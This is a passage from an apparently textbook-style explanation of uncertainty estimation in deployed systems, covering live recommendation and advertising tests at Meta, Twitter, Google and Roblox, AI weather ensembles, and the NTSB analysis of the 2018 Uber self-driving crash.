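Like the balloon trial, live tests on websites and apps run a method in real conditions. Users respond to each choice, later stages of the service react to the new scores, and the model has to answer requests as fast as they arrive. Most of these tests are A/B tests, in which a company gives randomly chosen users the new method, keeps other users on the old one and compares the two groups.

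The published record probably makes the methods look better than they are. A company can run many live tests and publish only the ones it is pleased with, usually as percentage changes in measures that outsiders can't check. Latency figures are often missing, even when the company chose the method for its low computing needs.

### New videos on Facebook Reels

A recommendation system has little data on a video that few people have seen. If it underestimates the video's appeal, it may never show the video and so never collect the data that would correct the estimate. Meta tried to address this on Facebook Reels with an epinet, a small add-on network that produces many plausible predictions from one run of a large model. Jeon and colleagues describe the test as the first use of an epinet in a live recommendation service.

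The epinet ran at the retrieval stage, where several sources each propose videos. A separate ranking model then chooses among the pooled proposals. The epinet controlled one source, which proposed videos that fewer than 10,000 users had seen. Facebook reserves some places for such videos, but each proposal still had to rank well.

Jeon and colleagues compared their method only with Meta's existing model, which always proposed the videos with the highest predicted scores. They did not test a deep ensemble, which would have needed about 100 copies of the model, or Monte Carlo dropout, which they considered a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty.

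The test lasted five days, with about 12 million users in each group. Videos with fewer than 10,000 impressions received 17% more impressions in total, and the least-seen videos gained the most. Likes and completed views per impression also rose. A third measure, based on whether people watched for long enough, improved less clearly. New videos may have taken places from other videos, so the 17% increase does not mean that people watched 17% more Reels.

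The comparison also tested two changes at once, the epinet and an extra prediction network, so some of the gain could have come from the extra network improving average predictions. A third group with the extra network but no epinet would have separated the two effects.

Jeon and colleagues give no latency figure, but the sizes of the networks allow a rough estimate. The existing model scores a video by comparing stored lists of numbers for the user and the video, which takes about 500 multiplications. The extra network and the trained part of the epinet together take about 1.1 million per video. For 10,000 candidate videos, that is 11 billion multiplications, or about 1 ms on a processor that performs 10 trillion a second. The delay for one user would be small, but each request would need about 2,000 times as much arithmetic for this step.

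### An advertising test at Twitter

An earlier test at Twitter had more mixed results. In *Deep Bayesian Bandits*, Guo, Ktena and colleagues (2020) worked on the model that predicted how likely a user was to click on an advertisement. Twitter retrained this model continuously on clicks and released a new version every ten minutes. Because the model chose which advertisements to show, it learned little about the ones it rated poorly.

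Guo and colleagues added dropout only to the second-to-last layer. For each prediction, the system ran the large lower layers once and the small final part 100 times, dropping different units each time. The best version had 25 dropout units, so running the final part 100 times took about 2,500 multiplications. The lower layers took at least 200,000, so running the whole network 100 times would have taken at least 20 million.

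The system then scored each advertisement by the fifth-highest of its 100 predictions. This approach, called an upper confidence bound, favours options that might be very good. Thompson sampling would have used one of the 100, picked at random.

The live test ran for two weeks on 2% of Twitter's traffic. The new system served about 2% more advertisements, with no significant change in revenue or serving speed. Guo and colleagues report no direct improvement in product measures. If revenue was exactly flat, each advertisement earned about 2% less on average.

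Other parts of the service relied on realistic click rates, so the high scores caused problems there too. Guo and colleagues lowered every score by multiplying it by the same constant. This keeps the advertisements in the same order but cannot fully restore calibration. Suppose two advertisements both have an expected click rate of 1%, but the estimate for the second is less certain, so their scores are 1.2% and 3%. No single constant can bring both scores back to 1%. Halving them, for example, gives 0.6% and 1.5%.

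Exploration improved the training data. Guo and colleagues compared the models on advertisements that Twitter had served at random. The exploring model gave a clicked advertisement a higher score than an unclicked one 68.4% of the time, versus 67.1% for the existing model. In an earlier live test, exploring by sometimes choosing advertisements at random doubled the rate of negative reactions, such as dismissing an advertisement. That rate did not rise when dropout guided the exploration.

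The saving at run time required more training. In a simulation with 120 users and 300 advertisements, the dropout version at first earned fewer clicks than a system that explored by choosing at random 10% of the time. It overtook that system only after five times as many rounds of initial training.

### Why an ordinary A/B test can miss the benefit

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why results like Twitter's may understate the value of exploration. An A/B test normally divides the users, but both groups share the same videos or advertisements. If the exploring group discovers a good new video, the other group can also benefit, but only the exploring group bears the downside of being shown uncertain videos.

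Su and colleagues therefore divided both the videos and the users on a large short-video service at Google. For example, 5% of users saw only a particular 5% of the videos. They first tested a simple system that reserved places for new and rarely seen videos. After this initial help ended, about 50% more videos reached 10,000 positive interactions within three months. That system did not use uncertainty estimates, so the result supports exploration in general.

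They then tested Thompson sampling with an uncertainty estimate from the last layer of the ranking network. The variance has the same form as in last-layer Laplace. The system computed the covariance matrix, which requires a matrix inversion, only once per training run. The network had 128 main features, and each candidate video then required about 16,000 multiplications and one random draw.

The number of videos that reached 100 positive interactions within a week rose by 5.3%. In an ordinary A/B test on 0.3% of traffic, positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. The number of satisfied daily users also rose over the six weeks of the test.

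Su and colleagues also checked the estimates against an ensemble of five models. Both methods gave higher uncertainty for newer and less popular videos, with similar correlations. However, they had scaled the last-layer variance to roughly match the ensemble's, so the check supports the ranking of videos by uncertainty more than the size of the estimates. They do not report how long the calculation takes for each request.

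### Thompson sampling learned in advance

When someone uploads a video from a phone, Meta's app has to choose its quality. A high-quality video looks better, but its larger file makes the upload more likely to fail. Thompson sampling suits this choice, but drawing from a posterior on a cheap phone may take too long. Namkoong, Daulton and Bakshy (2026), in *Distilled Thompson Sampling*, move that work to a server, in five steps:

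1. A small policy network on the phone receives details such as the file size and connection type, and gives a probability for each quality setting. The app draws a setting from these probabilities.
2. The service records the details, the setting and whether the upload succeeded.
3. From time to time, a server updates the posterior with the new records.
4. For a large number of stored situations, the server draws from the posterior and notes which setting Thompson sampling would choose.
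5. The server trains the policy network to imitate those choices and sends the new version to the phones.

The training loss in step 5 is the NLL of the simulated choices. It is lowest when the policy's probabilities match how often Thompson sampling would choose each option. In the earlier example of two advertisements, a perfect policy would choose A 64% of the time and B 36%. The situations in step 4 do not need known outcomes, so a company can use hundreds of millions of its existing records.

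In a 2023 manuscript of the same work, Namkoong and colleagues timed the decisions on a server processor. The table compares the imitating policy with two kinds of ordinary Thompson sampling. One computes a posterior for the last layer of a neural network, and the other picks at random from several stored networks. Each time is an average over 100,000 decisions.

| Test problem | Options | Last-layer posterior | Several stored networks | Imitating policy |
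|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to eat a mushroom | 2 | 0.83 ms | 0.24 ms | 0.19 ms |
| Artificial exploration problem | 5 | 1.49 ms | 0.24 ms | 0.18 ms |
| Video quality | 7 | 1.93 ms | 0.24 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Dose of a blood thinner | 20 | 4.81 ms | 0.23 ms | 0.18 ms |

The last-layer method slows down as options are added because it needs a separate posterior draw for each one. The policy takes about the same time regardless, so it goes from being about 4 times faster to 27 times faster. It is only slightly faster than stored networks but needs much less memory. Even 5 ms would be a small part of the 100 ms available to an advertising service, so the time saved matters most on slow phones. Namkoong and colleagues did not publish times measured on phones or the latency of the slowest decisions.

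In these tests, the policy's rewards were about as high as those of the Thompson sampling it imitated. Namkoong and colleagues also prove that, averaged over the prior, the imitating policy's total regret is at most

$$R_T+L\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}_t]}$$

$R_T$ is the kind of bound that also applies to Thompson sampling with equally infrequent updates. $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence between Thompson sampling's choice probabilities and the policy's at decision $t$, and $L$ reflects the size of the rewards. If $L$ is 1 and the divergence averages 0.0002, imitation adds at most 0.01 to the regret per decision.

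The policy's mistakes affect the data that later versions learn from, so small errors could in principle compound with each update. The bound shows that, on average, they add up rather than compound. Namkoong and colleagues suspect that they could still compound in the worst case.

Using an old policy between updates causes a separate loss. Suppose the policy shows advertisement B to 36% of users, and B then fails ten times in a row. Ordinary Thompson sampling would almost stop showing B, but a policy that the server updates only every 1,000 decisions keeps showing it at the same rate, to about 360 people in all.

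The test problems do not measure this loss, because the researchers updated both methods equally rarely, usually every 1,000 decisions. In theory, the loss depends on how much the system could have learned between updates. Namkoong and colleagues bound this loss by starting with a period of deliberate exploration, which they call impractical. Their bound still contains a factor that grows extremely fast with the number of features.

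Meta tested the method in randomized trials on several products. The share of videos that kept their full 1080p resolution increased up to fivefold, and people watched between 0.27% and 1.1% more video, depending on the product. Meta then adopted the method, which handles millions of uploads a day. The control groups used Meta's previous upload rules, so the trials show that a learned policy was better than those rules, but not how much of the gain came from using uncertainty, because no group used a learned policy without exploration.

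### Computing uncertainty beforehand, or in a small part of the model

A more recent system at Roblox, the gaming platform, reacts between updates. Advertisers often upload several versions of an advertisement, with different images, titles or videos. *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking* (Han, Moparthi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast stage that shortlists these versions before a slower model ranks them for each user.

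A new version has few results of its own, so the system borrows from the campaign it belongs to. If the campaign's estimated success rate is $\mu$ and the version has had $y$ successes in $n$ showings, its estimated rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\kappa\mu+y}{\kappa+n}$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the number of showings at which the version's own record counts as much as the campaign's. For example, with $\kappa=200$ and $\mu=2\%$, a version with 3 successes in 50 showings gets an estimate of 2.8% instead of its raw rate of 6%. A batch process sets $\kappa$ and the campaign-level figures hours ahead. Live counters update the version's own record after every showing, so the posterior changes without retraining. The system then draws one success rate for each version from a Beta distribution whose mean is that version's estimate.

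Han and colleagues timed the method by replaying recorded requests with more than 1,000 versions each. Computing the scores took 0.08 ms, choosing the shortlist took 2.1 ms and the slower ranking model took 39.4 ms. The total was 41.6 ms, compared with 41.5 ms for a random shortlist of the same size, so using uncertainty added almost no latency.

The shortlist raised the predicted success rate by 8.1% compared with picking one version per campaign at random, while a random shortlist of the same size raised it by 2.8%. Ranking by the posterior mean, without random draws, raised it by 9.5%. Exploration therefore reduced the immediate gain, and a replay can't show the later benefit because no user ever sees the newly chosen versions. The success rates also came from another model's predictions, not real behaviour. Roblox put the method into production after a live A/B test, but the detailed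 results come from the replay.

All five systems either avoid running the computationally intensive part of the uncertainty calculation at decision time or limit it to a small part of the model.

| System | Prepared beforehand | Computed for each request | Published timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter advertisements | Network weights, updated every 10 minutes | One pass through the lower layers, 100 through the last part | No significant loss of speed |
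| Facebook Reels | Network weights, updated hourly | One random index, then a small network for each video | None |
| Google short videos | Covariance matrix, once per training run | One variance and one draw per video | None |
| Meta video uploads | Posterior and imitating policy | One pass and one draw | 0.17 to 0.19 ms on a server |
| Roblox advertisements | Campaign-level estimates | Counters and one draw per version | 0.08 ms for over 1,000 versions |

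This design works when the slow part stays valid until the next update. A recommendation service's information about a campaign changes over hours, but a pedestrian's position can change in well under a second, so a car has to recompute at least that part of the estimate for every decision.

### Weather forecasts: time for a full ensemble

Weather services have hours to prepare a forecast, so they can run every member of an ensemble in full. In July 2025, ECMWF added an AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside its physics-based one. Both have 51 members, but the AI version uses a coarser grid of about 31 km. ECMWF says the AI version runs more than ten times as fast and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

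Google's GenCast is a diffusion model that takes about eight minutes to produce one 15-day forecast on a single chip (Price and colleagues, *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, 2024). Google's WeatherNext 2, released in November 2025, takes less than a minute. It runs the network once per time step instead of many times, and a random vector makes each forecast different. The forecasts in an ensemble come from four separately trained networks (Alet, Price and colleagues, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, 2025), so the method combines a small deep ensemble with a random input like an epinet's.

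AIFS ENS and WeatherNext 2 both learn how far their members should differ by minimising a version of the continuous ranked probability score. For members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and an observed value $y$, the basic form is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}|x_m-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m,k}|x_m-x_k|$$

The first term is the members' average error, and the second lowers the score as the members spread out. If the temperature is equally likely to turn out as 11°C or 15°C, an ensemble with one member at each value scores 1 either way. An ensemble with both members at 13°C scores 2, which is worse.

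Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center used the spread of a Google ensemble forecast when Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025. According to *The Guardian* (2025), the forecaster on duty, Philippe Papin, predicted that the storm would reach Category 4 within 24 hours. Papin noted that about 40 of the 50 ensemble members had it reaching Category 5, but he did not forecast that because the storm's track was still uncertain. Melissa did reach Category 5. Forecasters can check whether an 80% share of members means an 80% probability, but only over many storms.

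A 50-member ensemble is ready in under a minute if each member has its own chip. That is fast for a weather forecast, but the humanoid robot goes through up to 3,000 control periods in that time.

### The Uber test-vehicle accident

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructs what the car's software did. The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was roughly 110 m away and travelling at about 71 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s², it could have stopped in about 28 m.

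| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Either not moving or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
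| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, but the software delays braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Warning sounds and the car begins to slow |

The software failed to handle its uncertainty about what the object was. It acted on one label at a time, and whenever the label changed, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A system can measure how an object is moving without knowing what it is. Suppose each position measurement has a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Two measurements one second apart then give the sideways speed with a standard deviation of about 0.28 m/s. The system could clearly distinguish a person crossing at a walking pace of 1.4 m/s from a stationary object, even if it gave equal probabilities to "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown".

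A second failure was that the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Better probabilities for the paths it included would not have corrected that omission. A measure of epistemic uncertainty might have flagged the situation as unfamiliar, but this would have helped only if the designers had also programmed a cautious response, such as slowing down.

The delay before braking was a failure of the decision rule. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency, because the system produced false alarms. During that second, the software could check the danger or the human operator could take over, while the car covered about 19 m. A rule based on expected loss would have weighed the probability of a collision against the harm from braking needlessly, whereas the fixed delay did not depend on either.

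Full braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the one-second delay would not have prevented the collision, but it would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. By the end of the delay, a crash was unavoidable. The software was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a crash, so in effect the design did not account for the benefit of hitting someone at a lower speed.

Other causes had nothing to do with uncertainty estimates. The Safety Board concluded that the accident probably happened because the operator was looking at a mobile phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. The Board did not list slow computing among its findings, and in 5.6 seconds the car could have run 280 forward passes of 20 ms each.

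Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the revised system began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the accident with that system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to below 16 km/h before impact in the other three.
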